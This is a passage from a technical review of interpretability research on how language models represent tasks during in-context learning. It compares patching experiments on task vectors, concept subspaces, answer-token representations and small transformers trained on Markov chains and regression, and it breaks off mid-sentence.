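Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found a much later transition. They begin with a linear model of in-context learning, in which every task is a vector $w = U\beta$. The matrix $U$ is the same for all tasks and has many more rows than columns, so tasks differ only in the few numbers in $\beta$. If transformers work similarly, a small set of directions in the hidden state should carry most of the information about the task. Tang and colleagues call the span of these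 directions a *concept subspace*.

Researchers tested Llama-3-8B on 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 demonstrations per prompt. For each query, they ran a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for instance with shuffled answers. They then copied the hidden state at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run. Copying it at layers 0–14 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Recovery became visible around layers 15–20 and rose steeply after layer 21.

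For their main experiments the researchers chose layer 30, where the model has at most two layers left. Accuracy there was 40.0% in the baseline run and 66.0% with clean demonstrations. Copying the whole hidden state raised it to 65.5%. They then replaced only the part of the state inside the concept subspace:

$$\tilde r = r^{\text{corr}} + P\,(r^{\text{clean}} - r^{\text{corr}})$$

The matrix $P$ keeps 73 of the state's 4,096 dimensions (the estimate ranged from 68 to 73 across runs). Replacing only these dimensions gave 60.5% accuracy, which recovers 20.5 of the 26 lost percentage points (78.8%). Replacing the other 4,023 dimensions recovered nothing. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional patch at layer 27 recovered 83.7% of the lost accuracy.

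### Does the late patch carry the task or the answer?

The clean and corrupted runs have the same query, so the clean state at layer 30 may already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a dummy query. Tang and colleagues do not report an equivalent test using a state from a different query of the same relation.

The method for finding the subspace makes this problem worse. For each prompt, it takes the hidden state and the vector that the model's output matrix assigns to the first token of the correct answer. It then keeps enough of the directions in which the two vary together to account for 98% of their shared variation. These directions can separate individual answers, such as Berlin and Paris, as well as types of answer, such as cities and languages.

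The number of directions suggests that they reflect both the relation and the particular word. If they reflected only differences between relations, 34 relations could produce at most 34 directions, but the method keeps about 70. In a follow-up experiment with just two tasks, translating English words into French or Spanish, the method kept 92. Most of those must reflect the particular word rather than the choice of language.

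Tang and colleagues took an entity that appears in two relations and patched its state under one relation (the new one) into a run on the other. With the learned subspace, 58.8% of the predictions followed the new relation. In the controls, the figure was 2.5% with no patch, 2.3% with random directions, and 3.3% with a same-sized subspace from an unrelated task. The result therefore depends on which directions the patch changes, not just how many. But the entity is the same in both runs, so the patched state may contain its answer under the new relation, in which case directions that encode answers would also pass these controls.

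Changing the format of the prompt gave similarly ambiguous results. Inside the subspace, states for the same prompt in different formats had a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for the full states. The subspace therefore leaves out much of the effect of wording. But the answer also stays the same when a prompt is reworded, so the similarity could reflect the shared answer.

Repeating the relation swap at every layer gives better evidence. Replacing the full state starts to change the model's answer in the middle layers, at an earlier layer than replacing the subspace does. Tang and colleagues think the task information is present there but not yet compressed into a few directions. Because the researchers build the subspace from answers, it's also possible that the middle layers hold the task and the answer appears later.

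The rest of the hidden state sometimes matters too. In another experiment, the researchers took the change that demonstrations made to the hidden state and added it to a run without them. When they added only the part outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39% with one demonstration to 58% with twelve. The part inside gave 51% with one and about 66% with twelve. Tang and colleagues therefore call the subspace the dominant, but not the only, carrier of the task signal. Much of that signal is probably the answer itself, given how late the patch is and how they construct the subspace.

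### Stable structure in a larger model

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how the hidden state for one task varies with the query. Their main task gives the model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asks for the word. In Llama-3.1 70B, the main directions of variation at the last token change quickly until about layers 36–40 of 80, then stay similar from layer to layer. They conclude from interventions that the model uses the subspace shared by these later layers to make its predictions, and that attention heads in early-to-middle layers help construct it.

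The number of dimensions needed to describe the states rises sharply at the same depth. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that states for the same task become more compact relative to the distance between tasks, because Xu and colleagues compare different queries within a task. Their subspace therefore has to separate "moon" from every other possible answer. Their measurement shows when the model has a stable representation of what the query describes, but not necessarily when it has identified the task.

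### Comparing the layers

| Study | Model | Method and event | Site | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sia and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B | Context masking: plateau | All tokens after the demonstrations | 25 of 32 | 78% |
| Sia and colleagues | BLOOM 3B | Context masking: plateau | All tokens after the demonstrations | 15–20 of 30 | 50–67% |
| Sia and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Context masking: plateau | All tokens after the demonstrations | 13–15 of 32; 18 into French | 41–47%; 56% |
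| Sia and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Context masking: plateau | All tokens after the demonstrations | 13 into English, 16 into French, of 32 | 41%, 50% |
| Sia and colleagues | StarCoder2-3B | Context masking: plateau | All tokens after the demonstrations | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Tikhonov and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Patching into a bare prompt: peak | Final separator | 15 of 32 | 47% |
| Jiang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Clustering and connections between tokens: turning point | Final separator | About 15–16 | About half |
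| Tang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Patching with the same query: steep rise | Last prompt token | After 21 of 32 | Over 66% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3.1 70B | Similarity between layers: start of stable stretch | Last prompt token | 36–40 of 80 | 45–50% |

The masking plateau and the best layer for a task vector mark different events. At the plateau, the task information may still be in the query tokens and reach the final separator later. A task vector works only if that information is already at the separator, and its best layer falls after the task information arrives there but before the dummy query's answer does.

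Patching with the same query has no such upper limit. The answer in the clean state is usually right, so recovery can keep rising to the last layer. This helps explain why the two patching methods give such different layers for Llama-3-8B. The distinction also fits the proposal in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (Tao, Chen and Liu, 2024), which locates an inference function and a verbalization function in specific layers of several models.

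It doesn't fully explain why Tang and colleagues recovered so little at layer 15, since a clean state at that layer should already contain the task. The misleading demonstrations in their corrupted runs might override the patch, because later layers can still attend to them. But in Hendel and colleagues' tests, with other models and simpler tasks, a patched vector usually overrode conflicting demonstrations. The corrupted prompts may also have conveyed much of the task. A list of countries with shuffled capitals still shows that the answers should be capitals, so the missing 26 percentage points may reflect something other than the identity of the task.

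A layer sweep that patches only one token may also find no useful layer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that patching a single position transferred the task in 0% of cases at each of Llama-3.2-3B's 28 layers, although a probe could identify the task perfectly at the same positions.

Most of these models have about 30 layers, so a peak at layer 15 is also a peak at half depth. We need models of different depths to tell whether the absolute or the relative position matters. Hendel and colleagues' three LLaMA models differ in depth but peak at a similar layer, which suggests that the absolute position matters. Layer 15, for example, is 47% of the way through the 32-layer model but only 25% of the way through the 60-layer one.

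That pattern can't hold for every model. The smallest Pythia model in Jiang and colleagues' study has six layers, so any compression has to happen much earlier. Relative depth doesn't give a general rule either, because GPT-Neo and LLaMA 7B both have 32 layers but their masking plateaus are about ten layers apart. Sia and colleagues could not explain such differences by model size or architecture, and they suspect that training data or the course of training may play a part. The task also matters, since reversing the direction of translation moves LLaMA 7B's plateau by about four layers.

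## Which tokens hold the task: the last one, or the answers in the examples?

Most of these experiments examine the final separator, but information about the task has to reach that token from the demonstrations. The answer tokens are the obvious place for it to collect on the way, because in "France → Paris", "Paris" is the first token whose hidden state can depend on both the input and the output. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) stopped the label words in classification prompts from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers clearly changed the model's behaviour, but doing it in the last five layers, or to random other words, made little difference. By the last layers, the label words had apparently collected what the model needed from the text.

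In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng and colleagues call the hidden state at one demonstration's answer token a *local task vector*. They propose that the model first stores each demonstration's information at its answer token, then gathers it at the final separator. In tasks such as naming capitals, the local vectors converge on a single vector at that separator. They argue that no such vector forms in tasks that require the model to work out a rule from several examples.

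### Capitals and string lengths

Zheng and colleagues studied two tasks closely, mainly in LLaMA 7B. The first is to name a country's capital, as in "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is", where the last "is" is the final separator. The second is to label a string of one to ten characters 0 if it has fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise, as in "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". The prompts had four demonstrations for capitals and eight for strings, which gave the two tasks similar accuracy.

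The example "Japan is Tokyo" is almost enough to identify the capitals task, which the model learned in pretraining. "monkeys is 1" fits many rules (the word is plural, it contains a "y", it has more than three letters), so the model has to combine several examples to infer the right one. The capitals task therefore tests task recognition, while the string task comes closer to testing task learning.

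The researchers first measured which connections between tokens matter. Like Jiang and colleagues, they gave each connection a saliency score based on its attention weight and that weight's estimated effect on the prediction. For each head, they multiplied the weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to it, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. They then added up these products over all the heads in a layer and took the absolute value. In layer 14, the highest scores in both tasks linked the answer tokens to the final separator. For capitals, the scores were higher for later demonstrations, which suggests that later answer tokens had also gathered information from earlier ones. The string task showed no such trend.

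Next they replaced the hidden states of the answer tokens with zeros or random values. Accuracy on capitals held up until they had erased every answer token, but accuracy on strings fell gradually as they erased more of them. We would expect this if every country-capital pair conveys the same thing, while each string supplies a separate data point about where the boundary lies.

In the string task, the answer tokens' states for strings of different lengths are easiest to tell apart at layer 2 and then become more mixed, but the states for 0 and 1 stay separate throughout. At each layer, the researchers found ten directions that carry string length and removed them from the answer tokens. This hurt accuracy in the early layers but hardly affected it from about layer 13.

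Zheng and colleagues conclude that by layer 13 the answer tokens hold a more abstract summary of each demonstration, which no longer depends on the exact length. Another possible reason is that information from the answer tokens has already reached the final separator by then, so any damage to them comes too late to matter. This is a serious possibility because, in their experiments, patches to the answer tokens work best before layer 13.

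### Patching the answers instead of the last token

In the patching experiments, the researchers compared the final separator with the answer tokens. For the separator, they copied its state into a prompt with only a query, as Hendel and colleagues did. For the answer tokens, they copied all of their states into a prompt with the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random answers, replacing the states of that prompt's answer tokens in order.

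On the capitals task, patching either the answer tokens or the final separator worked. Patching the answer tokens was most effective at layers 6–10, and patching the separator at layers 12–15, which is consistent with information flowing from the answer tokens to the separator. On the strings task, patching in the final separator's state from a single prompt left accuracy near 50%, the same as guessing 0 or 1 at random. Patching the answer tokens did better, and accuracy rose with the number of answer tokens patched.

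The table gives the best accuracies that Zheng and colleagues report. "Single" means the patched states came from one prompt, and "averaged" means they are the mean at each position over many prompts.

| Task | Model | With demonstrations | Final separator, single | Final separator, averaged | Answer tokens, single | Answer tokens, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | LLaMA 7B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
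| Person to religion | LLaMA 7B | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| String length, simple strings | LLaMA 7B | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| String length, varied characters | LLaMA 7B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| String length, simple strings | LLaMA3-8B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| String length, varied characters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Is the second number at least the first? (8 demonstrations) | Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
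| Antonyms | Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On simple strings, patching LLaMA 7B's answer tokens gives 66% accuracy, compared with 79% for real demonstrations. If we take 50% as the floor, the patch recovers 16 of 29 percentage points, a little over half. Using the final separator's state from a single prompt does worse, but averaging that state over many prompts raises its score to 63%, close to the 66% from patching the answer tokens.

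The comparison also favours the answer tokens because the two patches go into different prompts. The answer tokens' states go into a prompt with random answers, which still shows the answer format because it lists strings marked 0 or 1. The final separator's state goes into a query-only prompt with no such list, and the patched model often output something other than 0 or 1, which counted as an error. Some of the answer tokens' advantage may therefore come from the visible format. Patching the final separator's state into the prompt with random answers would remove this difference, but Zheng and colleagues don't report that test.

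Zheng and colleagues' other results don't all fit the distinction between knowledge and categorization. When Vicuna-7B compares two numbers, the averaged final-separator vector gives 80% accuracy, well above both the answer-token patches and the demonstrations. On antonyms, which they class as a knowledge task, the final separator's state almost completely fails in Pythia 2.8B. But Hendel and colleagues recovered more than half of the gap on antonyms by patching the same site in the same model. The two groups' different prompt formats ("is" versus an arrow) may explain the discrepancy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works in every model and task, and they describe their distinction as a practical contrast rather than a full classification.

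One control is hard to reconcile with their account of convergence. When the researchers replaced every answer-token state in a prompt with the average of those states, LLaMA 7B's accuracy fell to zero on capitals but stayed at 66% on simple strings. If the answer tokens carry the same task information for capitals and different information for strings, accuracy should have fallen more on strings. Perhaps averaging the states for "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa" produces a state that never occurs in ordinary use, whereas the string task has only two answer tokens to average. In the Pythia models, the same averaging reduced accuracy to about zero on every task, so the control may mostly measure how well a model works with unusual states.

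For answers longer than one token in LLaMA3-8B, patching the answer tokens gave 81% on translation and 61% on addition, while patching the final separator gave 79% and 50%. With 100 test queries per task, the difference on addition is 11 answers, which is suggestive but could be chance.

### Replacing every demonstration at once

In the experiment mentioned in the previous section, patching a single position in Llama-3.2-3B never transferred the task. The same researchers also patched many positions together. They used eight tasks: putting a word in capitals, giving its first letter, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number, classifying sentiment, giving an antonym and completing a pattern. Each prompt had five demonstrations in an "Input:" and "Output:" format.

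To transfer a task, the researchers averaged hidden states over ten prompts for that task (the source) and patched them into a prompt that demonstrated another task (the target). They then checked the model's output against both tasks. Patching either the last token of the demonstrations or the first token of the query produced the source task in 0% of cases. Yet a probe on the last demonstration token identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards.

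Replacing every demonstration token at layer 8 of 28 was much more effective. When the source task was capitalising a word and the target task was repeating it, the model performed the source task in 96% of 50 prompts. The rate was 15% at layer 4, 60% at layer 10 and 10% at layer 16. In smaller tests on three other models, patching also worked best about 30% of the way through the layers, with transfer rates between 40% and 90% for this pair of tasks. The best layer falls within the range that Zheng and colleagues found for answer tokens. The researchers give a similar explanation, that before layer 8 the demonstrations are not fully encoded, and after it the information has begun to move to the query.

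Replacing only the "Output:" parts of the demonstrations worked nearly as well and transferred the task in 90% of cases on average across three pairs of tasks. These parts contained about 19 tokens per prompt. Replacing up to seven of those tokens transferred the task in at most 1% of cases, and replacing ten did so in only 10%. The researchers infer that every output position contributes necessary information.

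That inference conflicts with another of their results. When they added strong noise to any one demonstration position, accuracy didn't fall, so no single position is necessary. The sharp threshold probably has more to do with the receiving prompt. If seven of the 19 tokens come from the source task, the other 12 still demonstrate the target task, which could lead the model to continue with it. A prompt with random answers, like the one Zheng and colleagues used, doesn't contain a competing task.

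Noise at the query position reduced accuracy by 53–100%. But the noise also damages the query, and a model can't capitalise a word it can no longer identify, so the drop doesn't show that the query token holds the task.

The 96% comes from one pair of tasks. The researchers report a mean of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, but averaging their table of individual pairs gives about 12%. Many of these pairs could hardly have succeeded. With doubling as the source task, the model would have to double a word, and doubling never transferred to any other task. In the transfer from capitalising to doubling, which scored 100%, success was too easy. A number has no capital form, so a model that repeats "37" answers the capitalisation task correctly.

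A fairer comparison includes only the four tasks that take ordinary words as input: capitalising, first letter, repeating and counting. They form 12 ordered pairs. Transfer was at least 50% in five pairs and zero in the other seven, six of which involve the first-letter task. Each pair was tested on only ten prompts, but a difference this large still needs an explanation.

### The output-template hypothesis

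The researchers propose that the answers jointly encode a template for the output, such as "one word", "a word twice" or "a single digit", rather than a rule that connects inputs to outputs. If so, a task would transfer only to a prompt with a compatible template. To explain why capitalising transfers to doubling but not the reverse, they add that a general template, such as a single token, can replace a more specific one, such as a single number, but not vice versa. They note that they came up with this added explanation after seeing the results and that it still needs testing.

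One of their format tests used sentiment classification with different labels. Patching from prompts with the labels "positive" and "negative" into prompts with "good" and "bad" gave 100% transfer, and the reverse gave 95%. When one of the two label sets was "+" and "-", the rates were 55% and 25%. The researchers see this as evidence for an abstract sentiment template separate from the particular labels. But both prompts already involve sentiment classification, so the patch has no new task to transfer. If success means the model switches from "good" to "positive", the patched states have transferred the labels. The model could do this by copying, because the state at an answer token usually still contains the token's identity.

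A second test patched the task of repeating a word into a task whose query gives the number of repetitions, such as "cat 3". Transfer was 100% when the number was two and 0% when it was three or four. A patch with no effect would produce the same results, because both tasks have the answer "cat cat" when the number is two. The researchers, however, take the results as strong evidence that the template fixes the number of output tokens.

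Their own comparison of token counts is also evidence against a fixed output length. Capitalising transfers well to repeating even though the answers differ in average length, while classifying sentiment hardly transfers to antonyms even though both tasks have one-token answers. Alignment still matters somewhat, since transfer from capitalising to repeating fell from 95% to 55% when the researchers shuffled the patched states among positions. Answers of different lengths put the source states in the wrong parts of the target prompt, which might explain some of the failures with the first-letter task without a template.

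In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether answer tokens carry a relation or only a format. In Gemma-2 2B, they changed only the information that the final separator received from the answer tokens. When the replacement came from other correct examples of the task, the model remained accurate. When it came from pairs such as "France, London" and "Canada, Beijing", the model failed, although every answer was still a capital city. This happened in four of five tasks, so the answer tokens must carry more than the type of output. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs.

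The Llama-3.2-3B researchers don't claim to have excluded abstract rules either. They suggest that the model may infer such a rule and that the template may only be the format in which it expresses the result. The string task supports this view. Every answer in that task is 0 or 1, so a model with only the template would have to guess, but patching LLaMA 7B's answer tokens gave somewhat better results than guessing.

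### Does the 0% result refute the final-separator vector?

In 2023, a single patch at the final separator kept most of the model's accuracy. Patching once in Llama-3.2-3B transferred nothing, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Patched tokens | Receiving prompt | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues, main test | Final separator | Query only | 18 tasks with one-token answers | 80–90% of ordinary accuracy |
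| Hendel and colleagues, conflicting tasks | Final separator | Demonstrations of another task | 3 pairs with the same inputs | 77–95% accuracy on the patched task |
| Zheng and colleagues | Final separator | Query only | 5 knowledge tasks, 4 categorization tasks | Often close to ordinary accuracy on knowledge, usually well below it on categorization |
| Zheng and colleagues | All answer tokens | Demonstrations with random answers | The same tasks | Usually close to ordinary accuracy on knowledge, partial recovery on categorization |
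| Llama-3.2-3B, one position | Last demonstration token or first query token | Demonstrations of another task | 8 tasks, often with different inputs | Source task in 0% of outputs |
| Llama-3.2-3B, many positions | All demonstration tokens | Demonstrations of another task | The same 8 tasks | Source task in 0–100% of outputs, depending on the pair |

Competing demonstrations make the Llama-3.2-3B test harder, but they can't fully explain the zeros, because the patched vector overrode competing demonstrations in the 2023 test of conflicting tasks. The patch site better explains the zeros. The final separator can collect the task from many tokens, so when only the last demonstration token is patched, the others still indicate the target task. The first query token also comes before the final separator, which can still attend to the original demonstrations in later layers.

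The Llama-3.2-3B paper's appendix also reports 0% transfer at layer 14 for a third site, called the "separator". This is more likely to be a separator next to the demonstrations than the "Output:" at the end of the prompt, because its probe accuracy reaches 100% by layer 4. The researchers describe the demonstration positions the same way and contrast them with the query position, where accuracy never rises above 83%. If the separator were the final "Output:", the result would contradict the 2023 finding much more directly.

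The zeros therefore don't refute the claim that a state at the final separator is enough to make a model do a task. To test the 2023 claim in Llama-3.2-3B, an experimenter would have to patch the state at the final "Output:" into both a query-only prompt and a prompt with competing demonstrations, using tasks that accept the same inputs.

### From the answers to the final separator

Much of this evidence fits a single route, in which information moves from each input to its answer token, and then from the answer tokens to the final separator. Bakalova and colleagues tested whether this route is enough by leaving intact only these connections and the one from the query to the final separator. For every other connection between tokens, they replaced the attention keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words. Gemma-2 2B kept at least 85% of its accuracy on copying words, forming the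 past tense and naming an athlete's sport.

On naming capitals and capitalising words, the model kept less than 60% of its normal accuracy. It also needed connections between one demonstration and the next, and restoring these brought accuracy with ten demonstrations to at least 90% of normal. Most of the added information still passes through the answer tokens, but some bypasses them, travelling from the earlier inputs to the query and then to the final separator. These connections carry information about what kind of input to expect, such as a country.

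The earlier separators turned out to be largely unnecessary, which may seem to conflict with what Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*. They broke Gemma-1 2B's hidden states into *features*, directions that each tend to represent one recognisable thing. Some features detect that a task has occurred, and others become active just before the model performs it. Across whole prompts, about 90% of the second kind's activity fell on arrow tokens and 6% on answer tokens. Disabling the detecting features also disabled the others, as expected if information flows from earlier tokens to the arrows.

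The two findings are compatible because every arrow in a prompt is the final separator of the prompt up to that point. After "hot → cold, big →", the model already has to predict "small", so it needs the task at the second arrow as much as at the last one. At the last arrow, the model can get the task from the answer tokens, so it doesn't have to get it from the second arrow. Earlier arrows can still be useful to experimenters. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes work in which combining hidden states from several arrows and layers improved the task vector.

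Classification with arbitrary labels fits this picture less well. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that, for example, label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo". In Qwen3-4B, the hidden state at each label token encodes both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. At the final arrow, about 90 attention heads in the upper layers attend to label tokens whose stored class matches the query's class and copy the label from there.

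Gao and Gao separated the two kinds of content by changing the labels and the sentences one at a time. An attention head uses a token's key to compute how much to attend to it, and copies information from the token's value. When they swapped the labels throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 carried 86% of the effect on the answer. When they replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, the keys in the same layers carried about 80% of the effect. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class had almost no effect, so the label token's influence on the answer depends on the class of its sentence, not its wording.

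In this mechanism, the query determines which answer tokens matter. Bakalova and colleagues found the opposite in their five tasks, where replacing the attention keys or queries with those from other valid prompts made almost no difference. In those tasks, any answer token can supply the task, and the final separator can hold a vector that works for every query. In the classification prompts, the mapping from classes to labels stays spread over the label tokens, and the final arrow receives only the label that matches its query. A vector saved with a compliment as the dummy query would contain "foo" at best, and one saved before the matching heads run might contain neither label. If LLaMA 7B handles the string task in a similar way, this could explain why the final separator's state so often failed to make the model answer 0 or 1.

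## How do the early layers build a task vector out of examples?

Task information often reaches the final separator through the answer tokens, but this doesn't explain how the model turns answers such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" into one representation of "name the capital". That computation is hard to trace in a model with hundreds of attention heads, so several groups have trained small transformers on artificial tasks. The researchers know every task these models have seen and can calculate the ideal answer to each prompt.

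### A circuit that recognises Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities given by a transition table. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ such chains, each with ten possible states. They drew the $K$ tables at random before training and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from one of the chains, and the model had to predict every next state with no label identifying the chain. Here the chain is the task, each transition is a demonstration, and the current state is the query.

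To trace the computation, the researchers took each connection between components, replaced the vector passing along it with an average over many sequences, and measured how much the prediction changed. In models that had memorised the chains, the important connections formed this circuit:

1. The first attention layer copies each state's predecessor to its position, so that every position holds a pair of neighbouring states.
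2. The first feed-forward network turns each pair into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$, the pair embedding.
3. The second attention layer attends broadly over the sequence and averages the pair embeddings. This average, $\varphi_n$, is the task vector.
4. The second feed-forward network, $\psi$, combines $\varphi_n$ with the current state to predict the next one.

In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

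where $\hat\pi_n$ is the predicted distribution over next states. This has the form that Hendel and colleagues proposed, with the first three steps as the learning algorithm $A$ and $\psi$ as the rule application $f$. However, $\varphi_n$ is the output of an attention layer, not a whole hidden state, which makes it more like a function vector.

### Two chains and five states

An average works well here because evidence about the chain adds up. By Bayes' rule, if all chains are equally likely at the start, the probability that chain $k$ produced the sequence is

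$$P(k \mid s_1,\dots,s_n) \propto P_k(s_1)\prod_{i=2}^{n} T^{(k)}(s_{i-1}\to s_i)$$

where $T^{(k)}$ is the chain's table and $P_k(s_1)$ is the probability that it starts in state $s_1$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each transition contributes a fixed amount of evidence, whatever the other transitions are.

Suppose two chains each have states A and B. The "steady" chain stays in its current state with probability 0.8, and the "restless" chain stays with probability 0.4. Both spend half their time in each state. The model sees A A B B B.

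| Transition | Probability if steady | Probability if restless | Evidence for steady, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → A | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
| A → B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1.58 |
| B → B | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
| B → B | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.00 |
| All four | 0.1024 | 0.0384 | +1.42 |

The odds are 8 to 3 in favour of the steady chain, a probability of 73%. The current state is B, so the ideal probability that the next state is also B is $0.73 \times 0.8 + 0.27 \times 0.4 = 0.69$.

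A pair embedding could do this with a single number, +1 for staying and −1.58 for switching. Averaging gives $\varphi = 1.42/4 = 0.35$. The decoder also needs the sequence's length, because an average of 0.35 means 73% confidence over four transitions but more than 99.99% over 40. The first state could supply the length. It has no predecessor, so its embedding can differ from the others, and its share of the average shrinks as the sequence grows.

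The example also shows why the first feed-forward network is necessary. The sequence A B A B B contains the same states as A A B B B, but it has three switches and one stay, which lowers the probability of the steady chain to 7%. In both sequences, the four transitions start from A twice and from B twice, and end in A once and in B three times. If the pair embedding were the sum of one vector for the first state and another for the second, both sequences would give the same average. The embedding has to represent the combination of the two states, which requires a nonlinear step before the averaging.

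### What the averaged vector contains

Gibson and colleagues tested the circuit by patching $\varphi$ in a model trained on 128 chains. They saved the second attention layer's output on a sequence from one chain and copied it into a run on a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted like an ideal observer that inferred the chain from the first sequence but took the current state from the second. In the two-chain example, copying $\varphi$ from A A B B B into a run that ends in A should make the model predict A with probability 0.69.

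This test separates the task from the query more cleanly than overwriting a whole hidden state, because the patch leaves the information about the current state in place.

It takes $\log_2 K$ bits to identify one of $K$ equally likely chains, or 7 bits for 128 chains. The researchers estimated how much information $\varphi$ carries about the chain and found that it grew towards this limit during training. The estimate assumes that the vectors for each chain follow a normal distribution. For 64 chains, the estimate unexpectedly fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to their method.

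The vector could identify the chain directly, or record how often each transition occurred and leave the decoder to identify the chain. To find out which, the researchers trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from $\varphi$. For comparison, they built some averaged vectors to identify the chain and others to record transitions. When $K$ was small enough for the size of the model, the chain was easier to read from $\varphi$ than from a vector built to record transitions, but the transition frequencies were never easier to read from $\varphi$ than from a vector built to identify the chain. The researchers conclude that $\varphi$ represents the *posterior*, the probability of each chain given the sequence so far.

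If so, the model uses the examples only to select a table already stored in its weights. This is task recognition, and Gibson and colleagues call the circuit a *task recognition head*.

### The same transformer can do without a task vector

When the training set contained many chains, the same architecture learned an induction head instead. Given A A B B B, the induction head averages the states that followed the two earlier Bs, and so predicts B. It never summarizes the whole chain, and it also works on chains outside the training set.

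With fewer than about 94 chains, the model learned the task-vector circuit without first forming an induction head. With more, the induction head formed first, but the model could switch to the task-vector circuit with further training. Gibson and colleagues estimate that this switch stops happening at about 7,000 chains. They extrapolated that figure from how the delay grew with the number of chains, so it is less certain than the lower threshold.

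The lower threshold seems to depend on how quickly each of the two circuits develops during training. When the researchers slowed the induction head's development, the threshold roughly doubled. When they fed the chain's identity directly to the second feed-forward network, which speeds up memorisation, it rose tenfold. The upper threshold probably reflects how many tables the decoder can store and retrieve. In a simplified version of the circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder changed it little.

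A task vector doesn't have to depend on memorisation, though. In the simplified version, an averaged vector with at least 100 numbers (enough for a ten-by-ten table) could support accurate predictions on new chains if the training chains were diverse enough. The decoder then read transition statistics from the vector instead of using it to select a stored table. The averaging circuit can therefore support task learning as well as task recognition, but it needs more dimensions than an induction head to do so.

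### Regression without a clear task vector

Yang and colleagues found that a small model can learn to use examples without collecting the task in one place. In their main task, each prompt has six hidden weights $w$, and the output for an input $x$ is $w^\top x$. They trained a three-layer version of GPT-2 on about 77 million prompts with up to 63 examples each.

The prompt format affected whether the researchers found a task vector. One formed at the output tokens when the prompt alternated inputs and outputs after a special starting token, where the researchers could insert a vector. When they put a separator between each input and output, as in "France → Paris", they found no task vector. They suggest that a pretrained model uses the meaning of an arrow as a cue to summarise the task, while a model trained from scratch on prompts with fixed positions does not need a delimiter.

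The vector usually worked best at layer 2 for linear regression in the three-layer model. It worked best at layer 3 of 6 for a version that takes the sine of $w^\top x$, and near the end of the model for a modular arithmetic task.

The regression model may also build its vector differently from the Markov circuit. In one attention head, each output token mainly attended to itself and the previous output token, so the model could be updating a running estimate of $w$ after each example instead of averaging over all the examples at the end. Attention patterns alone don't establish this, because they don't show what the head contributes to the prediction.

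Deeper models usually had less distinct task vectors. In some set-ups the vector was clearest after about four examples, then became more diffuse as the prompt grew. Ordinary eight-layer models did the tasks well from a full prompt but performed almost at random when patched. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can solve the regression directly in one pass and has less need for an estimate stored at an earlier token. The patched run is also unfamiliar to the model, because ordinary training never scores it on a prompt without examples. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, since shallower models had the same training and still responded to the patch.

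The researchers could make a strong vector form by adding a second term to the training loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i), f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, h_i^{l}), f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

The first term scores the model $M$ on the prompt $P_i$, which contains $i$ examples and a query. The second scores it on a prompt containing only the starting token $z$ and a new query, after patching in the hidden state $h_i^l$ that followed the examples in $P_i$. The experimenter chooses the layer $l$. Together, the terms train the model to store the task in a single hidden state and to use it from there.

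With this loss, patching worked almost as well as the full prompt, as long as $l$ was an intermediate or late layer. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was about the same with or without the loss, so the compact vector was not necessary for good in-context learning on these tasks. The loss did help with some unfamiliar prompts. The largest benefit reported on the three main tasks came when the rule changed partway through a modular arithmetic prompt, and models trained with the loss were much better at ignoring the outdated examples. The benefit on linear regression was slight.

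### Hidden states as mixtures of task vectors

If the model is unsure which task it is doing, its hidden state should reflect several possibilities. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested this in small models trained on three kinds of sequence: rolls of biased dice, linear regression and Markov chains. They define the task vector for task $k$ as

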